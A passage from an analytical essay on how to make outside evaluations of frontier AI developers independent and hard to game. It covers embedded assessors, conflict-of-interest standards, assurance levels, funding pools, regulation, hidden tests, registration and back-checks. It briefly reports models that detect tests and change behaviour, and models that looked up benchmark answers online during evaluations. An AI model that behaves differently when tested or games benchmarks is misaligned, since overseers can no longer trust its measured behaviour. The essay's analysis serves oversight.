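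In the second pilot, two METR employees and a Redwood Research scientist worked at OpenAI in July and August to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI first offered two days. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the visit grew to six days over three trips, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after pointing out gaps. If all three attended every day, they spent 18 person-days on site, slightly more than the 15 working days in METR's three weeks at Anthropic.

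They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, as Charnock and colleagues note. They also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the three as saying the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident". Because of these limits, the report is better evidence of the problems it found than of the absence of others.

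OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. METR and Redwood said the report had lost nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it reflected the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents.

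This is unusually direct evidence that dependence on access affects what evaluators write. This dependence affected how the researchers presented some things, but they still criticised OpenAI, and the report did the company considerable damage. METR had taken no money for the work, so a rule on payment alone would not have removed the effect. The researchers were at least partly concerned that the public would learn less if developers stopped admitting outsiders.

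### The terms OpenAI offered in November

In September Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI. OpenAI also published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before the findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it named its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which also covers dispute resolution, conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

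The four have different tasks. Apollo Research is assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR is conducting two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. ITPro reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is partly a technical service.

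Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

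These terms are better than some earlier ones. METR (2026) opened its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a warning that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. A communications team's job is to protect the company's image, so its approval gives readers more reason for doubt than a check for trade secrets would.

Apollo's access to staff is weaker. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of a fact that Apollo can learn only from an employee. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves in advance the employees whom Apollo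 may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee who knows about a problem may therefore have to raise it through the company, only weeks after OpenAI dismissed two researchers who believe it was for talking to evaluators.

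Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that in many cases the company also approves each member of the research teams, which means it can reject people. In the earlier example, where two of five honest auditors would pass a borderline factory, random assignment gave the factory a 40% chance of passing. If the factory knows how each auditor tends to judge and may reject two of them, its chance rises to two in three. With three rejections, it is certain to pass. Vetting for security is reasonable, but limiting the number of refusals and publishing the reasons for them would leave less room to use vetting to select lenient evaluators.

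OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Assessors can ask to speak to staff OpenAI hasn't approved. Thezvi welcomed the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but thought they fell short of Altman's promise.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. New evaluators make more beginners' mistakes, but they are also the least able to resist if the company refuses approval, because they have the least reputation to protect them.

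### Resident inspectors in nuclear plants and banks

Charnock and colleagues cite nuclear power and banking as precedents for evaluators working on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants. A federal regulation entitles them to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", and forbids plant staff to tell others that an inspector has arrived. The commission chooses the inspectors and reassigns them after at most seven years. Fees from plants fund most of the commission's budget, but a plant can't withhold its fee after a bad report.

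Even inspectors with these protections can miss a serious fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Resident inspectors worked at the plant while the hole grew. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the commission should have identified or prevented the damage but had not, partly because it regarded the plant as a good performer.

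Banking provides more evidence of deference. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks they supervised and a culture that discouraged dissent. Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, later said the New York Fed had fired her in 2012 because she refused to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

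Both cases show that inspectors can become too trusting even when the company they inspect doesn't pay them. Rotating inspectors reduces this familiarity, but some knowledge of the site is lost. Neither case compares resident inspectors with similar inspectors who only visit, so they can't show whether residence makes inspectors more lenient on balance.

Working on site gives inspectors more information, but their independence comes mostly from the law that admits them and the employer that keeps paying them. An AI evaluator working inside a developer gets some of that information but is there only with the developer's permission. Compared with testing through an API, this arrangement probably makes the evaluator rely less on the developer's account of itself and more on its goodwill. Fixed terms that the developer can't cancel would reduce the reliance on goodwill without increasing reliance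 on the developer's account.

Measures to protect trade secrets can also make evaluators more dependent on developers. Reuters reports that the companies were discussing whether to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An evaluator with access to only one developer has no alternative if that access ends. Supervising what evaluators take off the premises would protect secrets without increasing their dependence.

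### The open letter and the AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to set terms of their own. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, sets five conditions:

- Independence: developers don't own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant commercial business with it, and make no payment that depends on its findings.
- Range: each developer admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them report disagreements.
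- Transparency: evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak to the board directly. Redactions are limited in time and purpose.
- Protection from retaliation: evaluators have safeguards against lawsuits and funding that survives an unflattering report.
- Access: evaluators see what highly privileged employees see, except for customers' and other third parties' sensitive data, and can talk to staff one to one.

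More than 200 researchers had signed the letter by October, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics. OpenAI's November agreements don't meet the letter's condition on access. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is hard to reconcile with the condition on independence, because the two companies announced a large commercial partnership in December 2025. The letter isn't binding, but outsiders can use its conditions to check such agreements.

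The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard, as an example of suitable terms. Transluce, METR and SecureBio have begun to use it. The standard includes a checklist that evaluators complete for each report, so its effect depends heavily on the checklist's questions. Bak-Coleman, who also criticizes evaluators' shared funding, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that these questions miss several obvious conflicts.

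On the checklist, evaluators report whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has an offer to start there next month, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman gives an example of each problem. One person who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention the earlier job. In a November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, and the answer on the checklist was still "No".

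The standard's general wording is broader than this question. Section 2.4 requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and job talks with the assessed company are surely a potential conflict. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosure of the job talks, so readers did learn about them. His objection applies most strongly to the checklist, because a general duty leaves evaluators to decide which of their own interests matter. AEF-1 could easily fix this by asking about pending offers and about interests from a set period, similar to the 48 months that the scientific journal *PNAS* uses.

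Requiring evaluators to disclose past work for a developer would be better than excluding them for it. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, so a four-year ban would leave fewer qualified evaluators. With disclosure, readers could discount a report whose main author had recently left the company.

AEF-1 also requires that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This doesn't prevent a competitor from controlling the evaluator, though the standard would require disclosure of the competitor's shares. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which is now an assessor at OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025, though he doesn't claim that Anthropic controls it. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use a stricter rule for their medical guidelines. An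 expert with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

He also objects that donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A charity whose founder owns shares in a developer could fund an evaluator of that developer, or of its rival, without any disclosure in the report. Evaluators may not know what their donors own, but they could ask large donors and publish their answers or refusals to answer. Even with disclosure, the evaluator would still depend on the same money.

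Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard can't deal with evaluators' need for future access, and METR and Redwood's statement about the Hugging Face report supports his objection. No checklist can remove the pressure this need creates. The letter calls for protection from retaliation to address it, but outsiders couldn't easily identify retaliation if a developer quietly invited a different evaluator next time.

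### Four levels of assurance

An independent evaluation can still be shallow. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how deep an evaluation goes.

| Level | Typical duration | What the auditor can do | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test one system through an API, relying largely on the company's statements about the rest | Already |
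| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read internal records and interview staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Examine any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Search for active deception, with short-notice inspections by several teams | Possibly late 2027 |

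They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers. An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but it can't detect intentional concealment, so a developer that publishes only its favourable results can pass without making a false statement. AAL-2 auditors can catch this because they repeat some of the tests themselves.

Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, but its approved list of interviewees is narrower than the level's range of safety, security, policy and product teams. METR's three weeks at Anthropic don't fit the scale neatly, because one METR employee had deep access to a small part of the company.

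The levels mostly measure the depth of an audit. Brundage and colleagues ask for stricter independence at higher levels, but their summary mentions "independently selected" teams only at AAL-4, which may not be feasible before late 2027. A developer could therefore choose a friendly firm, give it good access and describe the result as AAL-2. To prevent this, the proposal includes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from seeking out favourable auditors, and requires disclosure of financial relationships.

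It also includes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body like the one that inspects American accounting firms. Government would give final approval to the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Lenient auditors would then risk losing all their clients at once, a threat that a single dissatisfied reader can't make. The body wouldn't change who hires auditors, and it would need protection too, since KPMG got inside knowledge by hiring from the accounting inspectors.

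Cooling-off periods address that risk. Brundage and colleagues would require one when people move between developers and auditors in either direction. The wait makes new auditors less likely to judge former colleagues' work. It also makes a job at the developer a less immediate reward for a favourable report, but doesn't remove that reward. If an evaluator earning $200,000 a year expects to earn $800,000 a year at the developer for five years, a one-year wait costs $600,000 but leaves a gain of $2.4 million over the other four.

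Charnock and colleagues use cooling-off periods to stop evaluators from taking trade secrets to a rival. A contract written for that purpose might bar an evaluator from joining the developer's competitors but not the developer itself, even though the prospect of a job there could bias the evaluator's report.

The evidence for this package is indirect, because nobody has yet compared AI audits at different levels or tested an AI audit overseer. More than 40 people contributed to the proposal, and several work for organisations that would carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. These contributors have relevant experience, but their organisations would gain work if governments adopted the proposal.

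### Pooled funding and assigned evaluators

Payment is easier to change than access. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund, paid for mainly by AI companies, that would select and pay assessors in place of the companies. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The paper estimates this share at $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. Even the lower figure is about three-quarters of the contributions METR received in 2024.

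An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set qualifications for assessors, rotate them between companies after a fixed period, and give them a protected channel for reporting interference. The fund would also need companies to give assessors access. Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure test environments and encrypted analysis so that assessors can evaluate a model without exposing its internal parameters.

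The fund removes the link between an evaluator's report on a client and that client's next payment. In the earlier example, a critical report cost a commercial evaluator $150,000 in expected income because the developer became less likely to renew. That loss disappears if the fund decides on renewals and the developer has no influence over the decision.

Even if developers pay evaluators through a shared fund, they could still punish critical reports by leaving it. Suppose five companies each pay a fifth of the fund's budget and one leaves after a critical report. The fund would lose 20% of its income, but the loss would be spread over all its evaluators, so each would have less reason to withhold criticism than if the developer paid it directly. However, the fund's managers would have a reason to avoid assigning strict evaluators to a company that threatens to leave. A compulsory levy would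 remove that reason because companies could not withdraw their funding.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. The Forum could do this quickly because it already has a safety fund, but its members are the companies being assessed. If those companies also wrote the fund's list of qualified assessors, they would regain some of the control over selection that the proposal takes from them. A single fund could also become the main customer of every evaluator, and its managers' beliefs would then influence which risks were studied.

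The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for taking selection and payment away from the assessed party, but it doesn't show what a pool would achieve alone. Random assignment would also be harder in AI, because only a few organisations can assess a frontier model's behaviour during training, whereas Gujarat had many firms able to measure the same pollutants. Once a speciality has several qualified firms, the fund could assign evaluators at random within it.

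### What the law requires

All the safeguards so far rely on agreements that developers can decline. Three documents that apply to the largest developers mention outside evaluators. The documents differ mostly in legal force.

| Document | Who selects | Who pays | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Not specified, so the company | Not specified | Voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, which must "ensure" that evaluators do the work | Not specified in the clause on evaluators | Voluntary to sign, but tied to a legal duty |
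| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, which must "retain a third party" | The developer, as the auditor's client | Statutory for large frontier developers |

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. According to NPR, it commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. President Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but Reuters notes that it doesn't explain how the reviews should work. OpenAI has said that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, so it apparently believes that terms giving it a choice of interviewees satisfy the accord.

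The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them. Providers can meet that duty by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and those that don't sign it must show compliance in another way. Signatories commit, in Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety chapter, to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". They may skip external evaluation if their model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers an incentive to judge the available ones unqualified.

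Much therefore depends on what counts as qualified and independent, which the EU hasn't settled. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, describes work on a system for scoring evaluators. Experts from 19 organisations discussed a draft in July. Evaluators should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence", and participants suggested criteria for scoring managerial and financial influence. The AI Office, which oversees the Act's rules on these models, says its views may still change.

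A strict reading of "financial" could exclude any firm that the developer pays. Evaluations would then need pooled or public funding. A looser reading could allow a fee that was a small share of the firm's income. Under either reading, the developer could still choose the most lenient evaluator with a passing score, unless the office assigned evaluators.

California lawmakers considered two other approaches in 2025. As introduced, AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers that chose certification some protection from lawsuits. A register helps expose bad auditors, and certifiers would risk losing the attorney general's approval. Under both bills, though, developers would still have picked their own auditor or certifier.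 In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues cited the EU code and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of legal requirements for outside evaluation, but mentioned neither California bill. Lawmakers had introduced both bills in a two-year session that ended on 30 November, and any bill that had not become law by then must be reintroduced.

SB 315 is the firmest of these rules. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Each year they must also "retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with that section of the law. The audit checks whether the developer has met these requirements, not whether its models are dangerous. A developer that commits to little outside testing in its framework could therefore pass the audit while doing little of it.

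Illinois's arrangement closely resembles the one at the control-group plants in Gujarat, where the law required an audit and each plant hired its own auditor. Illinois could keep the annual audit but have a state agency assign the auditor from an approved list, with the developer paying the agency a fixed fee. The developer could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract, though the auditor would still need enough access to find what the developer had left out.

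## Tests that developers cannot prepare for or choose among

An auditor assigned and paid by the state would have little reason to favour the developer, but the developer could still mislead the auditor. If the developer knows the test in advance, it can prepare its model for that test and nothing else. Hiding the test makes this harder. The developer can also run many tests and show the auditor only the ones that went well, which is harder if the tests are registered before anyone runs them.

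### Volkswagen's emissions software

To approve a new car, American regulators relied on a laboratory test in which the car drives on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected this test. The software checked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the regulators' notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. If these matched the test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving it made them less effective. About 590,000 cars sold in the United States had such software, and some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

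Road tests exposed the difference. Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. In a state laboratory, the Jetta emitted about half the limit and the Passat a little over a third. The researchers had found no faults in the cars. They also began the road tests with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones, so the starting conditions can't explain the gap. The third car, a BMW, met the limit everywhere except on hilly rural roads.

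The non-profit that commissioned the study had found high emissions from diesel cars in Europe and suspected that European tests were weaker than American ones. Nobody was trying to catch Volkswagen. The non-profit's director told Scientific American that without random testing, a manufacturer might not get caught. The threat of a fine had already failed to prevent this kind of cheating. In 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines had settled very similar charges for more than a billion dollars.

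Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass a test on real roads as well as a stricter laboratory test. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) explains that the road test allows emissions somewhat above the laboratory limit because portable instruments are less precise. Cars could at first emit up to 2.1 times the limit on the road, but by September 2023 this had fallen to 1.1 times. The centre, the European Commission's research service, has road-tested 117 cars since 2015. Most of the diesels approved under the old rules emitted far more than the limit. Some emitted several grams per kilometre, when the limit was 0.08 or 0.18. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules passed.

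This is a large improvement, but the centre drove the cars within the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles that the road test specifies, which manufacturers also know. The European Court of Auditors warned in *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) that manufacturers might tune cars for those conditions and leave emissions high outside them. It suggested testing cars under other conditions once they are in use. EU law now requires member states to check cars in use and allows independent groups to test them, although the auditors expected the cost to limit how many groups would do so.

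The comparison between Volkswagen and AI holds where a developer deliberately prepares a model for a test, for example by training it to refuse the test's questions while leaving the underlying knowledge in place. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, extends the comparison to any system that detects a test, secretly changes its behaviour and so gets a better result than it would in ordinary use. This definition includes models that learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it. It helps with detection, because the gap between test and use looks the same whether or not anyone intended it, but the Volkswagen case is not evidence of how often models develop such behaviour by themselves.

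The preprint also includes Meta's separate leaderboard version of Llama 4 Maverick. That case is closer to a manufacturer sending a specially built car to the laboratory, since the model didn't need to detect that it was being tested.

An evaluator can buy ordinary access to a released model and repeat questions it asked before release. A large difference in the answers would suggest that the developer had supplied a special version for testing. This check comes too late to inform the release decision, and it works poorly for tests of dangerous capabilities. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, so ordinary access can't show whether the earlier test understated what the model could do without those refusals.

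### Drawing tests at random

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyses preparation as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants the AI model to do well on every task that matters to society, and gives more weight to the more important tasks. The developer wants the highest possible score on the evaluator's test.

Neither player knows about every task. The developer may know of some that the evaluator has never considered, perhaps from private testing. But the developer doesn't know exactly which tasks the evaluator has, so it must guess how likely each one is to appear. The game then proceeds in three steps.

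1. The evaluator publishes its scoring rule and its method of selecting tasks.
2. The developer studies both and trains its model.
3. The evaluator selects the tasks and publishes the score.

If the evaluator always selects the same known tasks, the developer gains nothing by working on any others. Truong and colleagues prove that when those tasks leave out something that matters, no fixed published test can guarantee that the developer builds the model that would be best for society. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a hidden set, the developer does best by training for each task in proportion to how likely it thinks that task is to appear.

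Suppose a developer has 90 weeks of work to divide among ten equally important skills, and the evaluator tests three of them. A skill's score is ten times the square root of the weeks spent on it, so each extra week adds less than the one before.

| | Three skills announced | Three skills drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a skill counts | 1 for the announced three, 0 for the rest | 0.3 for each |
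| Developer's best plan | 30 weeks on each of the three | 9 weeks on each of the ten |
| Published score | 55 | 30 |
| Average over all ten skills | 16 | 30 |

Announcing the test leads to a much higher score but a much worse model. A customer who saw only the published scores would choose the worse model. The example depends on diminishing returns. If each week of work added the same number of points, the developer could expect the same score from any plan and would have no reason to spread its work.

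The evaluator doesn't need tests for all ten skills. Suppose it has tests for six and draws three of those each time, and the developer doesn't know which six. To the developer, each skill still counts with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the developer works on all ten, including the four that the evaluator couldn't have tested. An evaluator can therefore get a well-informed developer to work on more skills by revealing less about its test.

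This works only if the developer believes that the hidden test might cover those skills. A developer that expects every question to be in English will neglect other languages, however well the evaluator hides the questions. Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society is at most 4*B* × *D*. *B* is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task. *D* measures the gap between the developer's beliefs about the test and the tasks' true importance, and ranges from 0 if they match exactly to 1 if they don't overlap at all.

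Each round of testing also gives the developer a more accurate idea of what the hidden set contains. In the example with six hidden tests, each has an even chance of being used in any round. If the evaluator reveals the tasks it used, the developer will have seen between five and six of them on average after four rounds, and will notice that four skills never appear. Drawing fewer tasks per round reveals the hidden set more slowly but makes the scores noisier. Drawing four times as many roughly halves the random error in a score, provided the hidden set is large, but reveals tasks four times as fast.

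Truong and colleagues propose that evaluators keep looking for gaps in their tests, through users' reports of failures or reviews of coverage, and add tasks that fill them. They simulated 200 rounds using tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a public set of exam questions, with an evaluator that at first knew about only four of eight skills. The developer's model moved steadily further from what society needed when no tasks were added, but with regular additions it moved further away at first and then closer.

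The developers in these simulations were computer programs that followed the theory's assumptions, so the results don't show how real companies would react. Evaluators may also find it hard to add tests fast enough. HELM, a large public benchmarking project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

The theory fits hazard tests less well, because it assumes that the developer wants a high score and earns it through real improvement. Hiding the questions stops a developer from training its model to refuse those particular questions, but a developer that ran the test itself could still get a low score by putting too little effort into elicitation. An outside evaluator would have to do the elicitation as well as write the questions.

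### What secrecy costs

Public tests lose value even if no developer prepares for them. Hamin and Edelman searched old transcripts and found that in at least 0.3% of the logs from the benchmark Cybench, models had solved hacking tasks by looking up answers and walkthroughs online. In at least 0.1% of the logs from SWE-bench Verified, the model succeeded with a solution it had found in a newer version of the code. The models did this during the tests, but the same web pages can also enter a developer's training data, by accident or on purpose.

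Keeping a test hidden stops developers from preparing for it, but only until someone uses it. Most frontier models run on the developer's computers, so the evaluator has to send the questions there. The developer can promise not to keep them, but an outside evaluator cannot easily verify that. A leak would also be hard to notice, since the only sign might be a better score.

When test questions are hidden, a developer that scores badly can't show that the answer key was wrong, and readers can't judge whether the questions measure what the evaluator claims. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability. Whoever holds the questions also gains power over companies that want good scores, which is dangerous if the holder sells those companies training data.

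Evaluators can reduce these drawbacks by publishing a few sample questions, letting a second organisation inspect the rest in confidence, and releasing old questions after replacing them. Publishing retired questions helps developers prepare somewhat, because they learn the style of the test, but it also lets outsiders find mistakes and recheck old scores.

### Registering a test before running it

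Even a perfectly hidden test doesn't prevent selective reporting. A developer could let five evaluators test its model and publicise the two most reassuring reports. Medical researchers can also report selectively, because a trial of a heart drug can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure. By the usual statistical standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial on any one outcome. If researchers measure 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks beneficial is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%.

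Registration takes away this choice. Before they know the results, researchers file a public, dated record of what they will test and which outcome they will use to judge whether the treatment worked. They may still report other outcomes, but readers can see that none of these was the main one. A 1997 American law created a public registry for this purpose, ClinicalTrials.gov.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, an American government agency.

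| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| Article named its main outcome | 23 (77%) | 25 (100%) |
| Article had a diagram accounting for the patients | 5 (17%) | 14 (56%) |
| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 18 (60%) | 16 (64%) |

Among the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, almost half of these trials might have reported a success, close to the earlier rate of 57%. Kaplan and Irvin also considered whether later trials were harder to pass because they compared new drugs with effective older ones, but the share that used a placebo had barely changed. Company influence is also unlikely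 to explain the lower success rate, because companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have favoured positive results.

Kaplan and Irvin caution that their study can't establish that registration caused the decline. The sample is small. Around 2000, ordinary heart care also improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, and the funding agency became more involved in running trials. All the later trials had registered and none of the earlier ones had, so their study can't distinguish the effect of registration from the effects of other changes over the same period.

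Another difficulty is that 12 of the 25 later trials on the study's list were first funded before 1997, so they began before the registry existed. Registration could still have stopped the researchers running them from changing the main outcome just before publication, but it couldn't have bound them from the start. The study is suggestive evidence that free choice of outcomes had inflated the success rate, but weak evidence about how much of the fall was due to registration.

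### Registration and reporting standards for AI

An evaluator could register an AI evaluation by recording the version of the model, the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts at each task, the rules for discarding runs and the score that would change the release decision. A developer that had registered ten attempts per task couldn't report only the result after three. It could still test 27 variants, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, but readers would know that 26 other scores existed.

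A public record of the questions would let developers prepare for them, so evaluators can instead register a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the file of questions. The code doesn't reveal the questions, but anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has changed the questions.

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern what evaluators should report after testing. STREAM, the 2025 standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to disclose what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results informed their decisions. STREAM, the International Network's guide and the AEF-1 checklist all make it easier to judge the tests that appear in a report. These disclosures would not reveal a test that the developer had left out, unless someone had an earlier list of tests to compare with the report.

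There is little evidence on how well evaluators follow these standards, but experience in medicine suggests that voluntary guidelines achieve only partial compliance. The patient diagrams in the table are part of CONSORT, a 1996 reporting standard, and only 14 of the 25 later trials included one. All 25 named their main outcome, which they also had to declare in the registry. Some of these articles appeared before major journals began to require CONSORT in 2004, so the comparison is slightly biased against the guideline. Requirements that someone checks before publication are still more likely to work than advice about what a good report contains.

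Registration suits fixed tests better than open-ended probing. A specialist trying to get past a model's safeguards chooses each attempt based on the results of the previous one, and METR's employee at Anthropic couldn't have listed weaknesses that nobody knew about yet. An evaluator that had to follow a registered plan exactly would miss many of the most important problems.

It can instead register the fixed part and label everything else as exploratory. For AI hazards, the label matters less when the finding is alarming. An unplanned benefit in a drug trial may be due to chance, but a working exploit proves that the model could produce one, whether or not the tester planned to look for it. A reassuring result that was unplanned deserves more suspicion, because the tester may have tried several approaches and reported only the one on which the model failed at the hazardous task. Regulators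 could therefore require registration only for tests that a developer uses to argue that its model is safe.

### Repeating a sample of the tests

Registering a plan doesn't prove that anyone followed it. Back-checks, like those on the pollution readings in Gujarat, can provide some evidence that they did. A second evaluator would repeat a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model, and the original testers wouldn't know in advance which ones. Tests are easier to repeat on an AI model than on factory smoke, because a developer can store the model and let someone test exactly the same version months later.

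A small sample is enough to detect a large distortion. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 20 of 100 hacking tasks, but the model would have solved half of them if tested with full effort. If a second evaluator repeats 20 randomly chosen tasks with full effort, the model should solve about ten. The chance that it solves four or fewer, in line with the developer's claim, is less than 1%. The same sample would be almost useless for detecting a true rate of 25%, because the random error in a score from 20 tasks is about 9 percentage points, which is larger than the 5-point gap.

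The second evaluator should run some tasks with the developer's settings and others with its own. Repeating the developer's settings shows whether the developer reported its results honestly, but it would also reproduce a low score caused by poor tools or too few attempts. The evaluator's own settings can reveal that problem. If the evaluator gets no higher a score with them, the model may lack the ability, or both teams may have missed the same technique.

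As an easier check, a second evaluator could search a developer's original transcripts for discarded runs or altered scoring, using an AI tool like the one Hamin and Edelman used on their centre's transcripts. This requires the developer to keep complete records and hand them over. Evaluators can't assume that will happen, since OpenAI's first set of transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation was incomplete.

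Back-checks add cost and delay, and a second evaluator that depends on the developer for access may be as reluctant to criticise as the first. Back-checks also miss anything outside the sample. If the second evaluator samples from the published report, it can't discover tests the developer left out. It should sample from the registered list, so that unfavourable tests are as likely to be repeated as the ones the developer chose to publish.

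## Whether evaluation results should carry consequences

Registered plans and back-checks make it harder for a developer to hide an unwelcome result, but the developer still has a reason to hide it, because a high hazard score can mean losing months of work or a planned launch. One response is to reduce these consequences, so that the people running a test lose less by reporting it accurately. The opposite response is to keep them, because they force a developer to act when a model is dangerous.

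### The argument for lower stakes

The argument rests on the premises that people respond to consequences, as New York's teachers and Gujarat's auditors did, and that their responses are hidden and uneven, so readers can't simply correct for them. If both premises hold, readers learn more from a result when people have less at stake in it, as Frankel and Kartik also show formally. Developers should therefore separate the evaluations that staff use to learn what a model can do from those used to decide whether the developer may release it.

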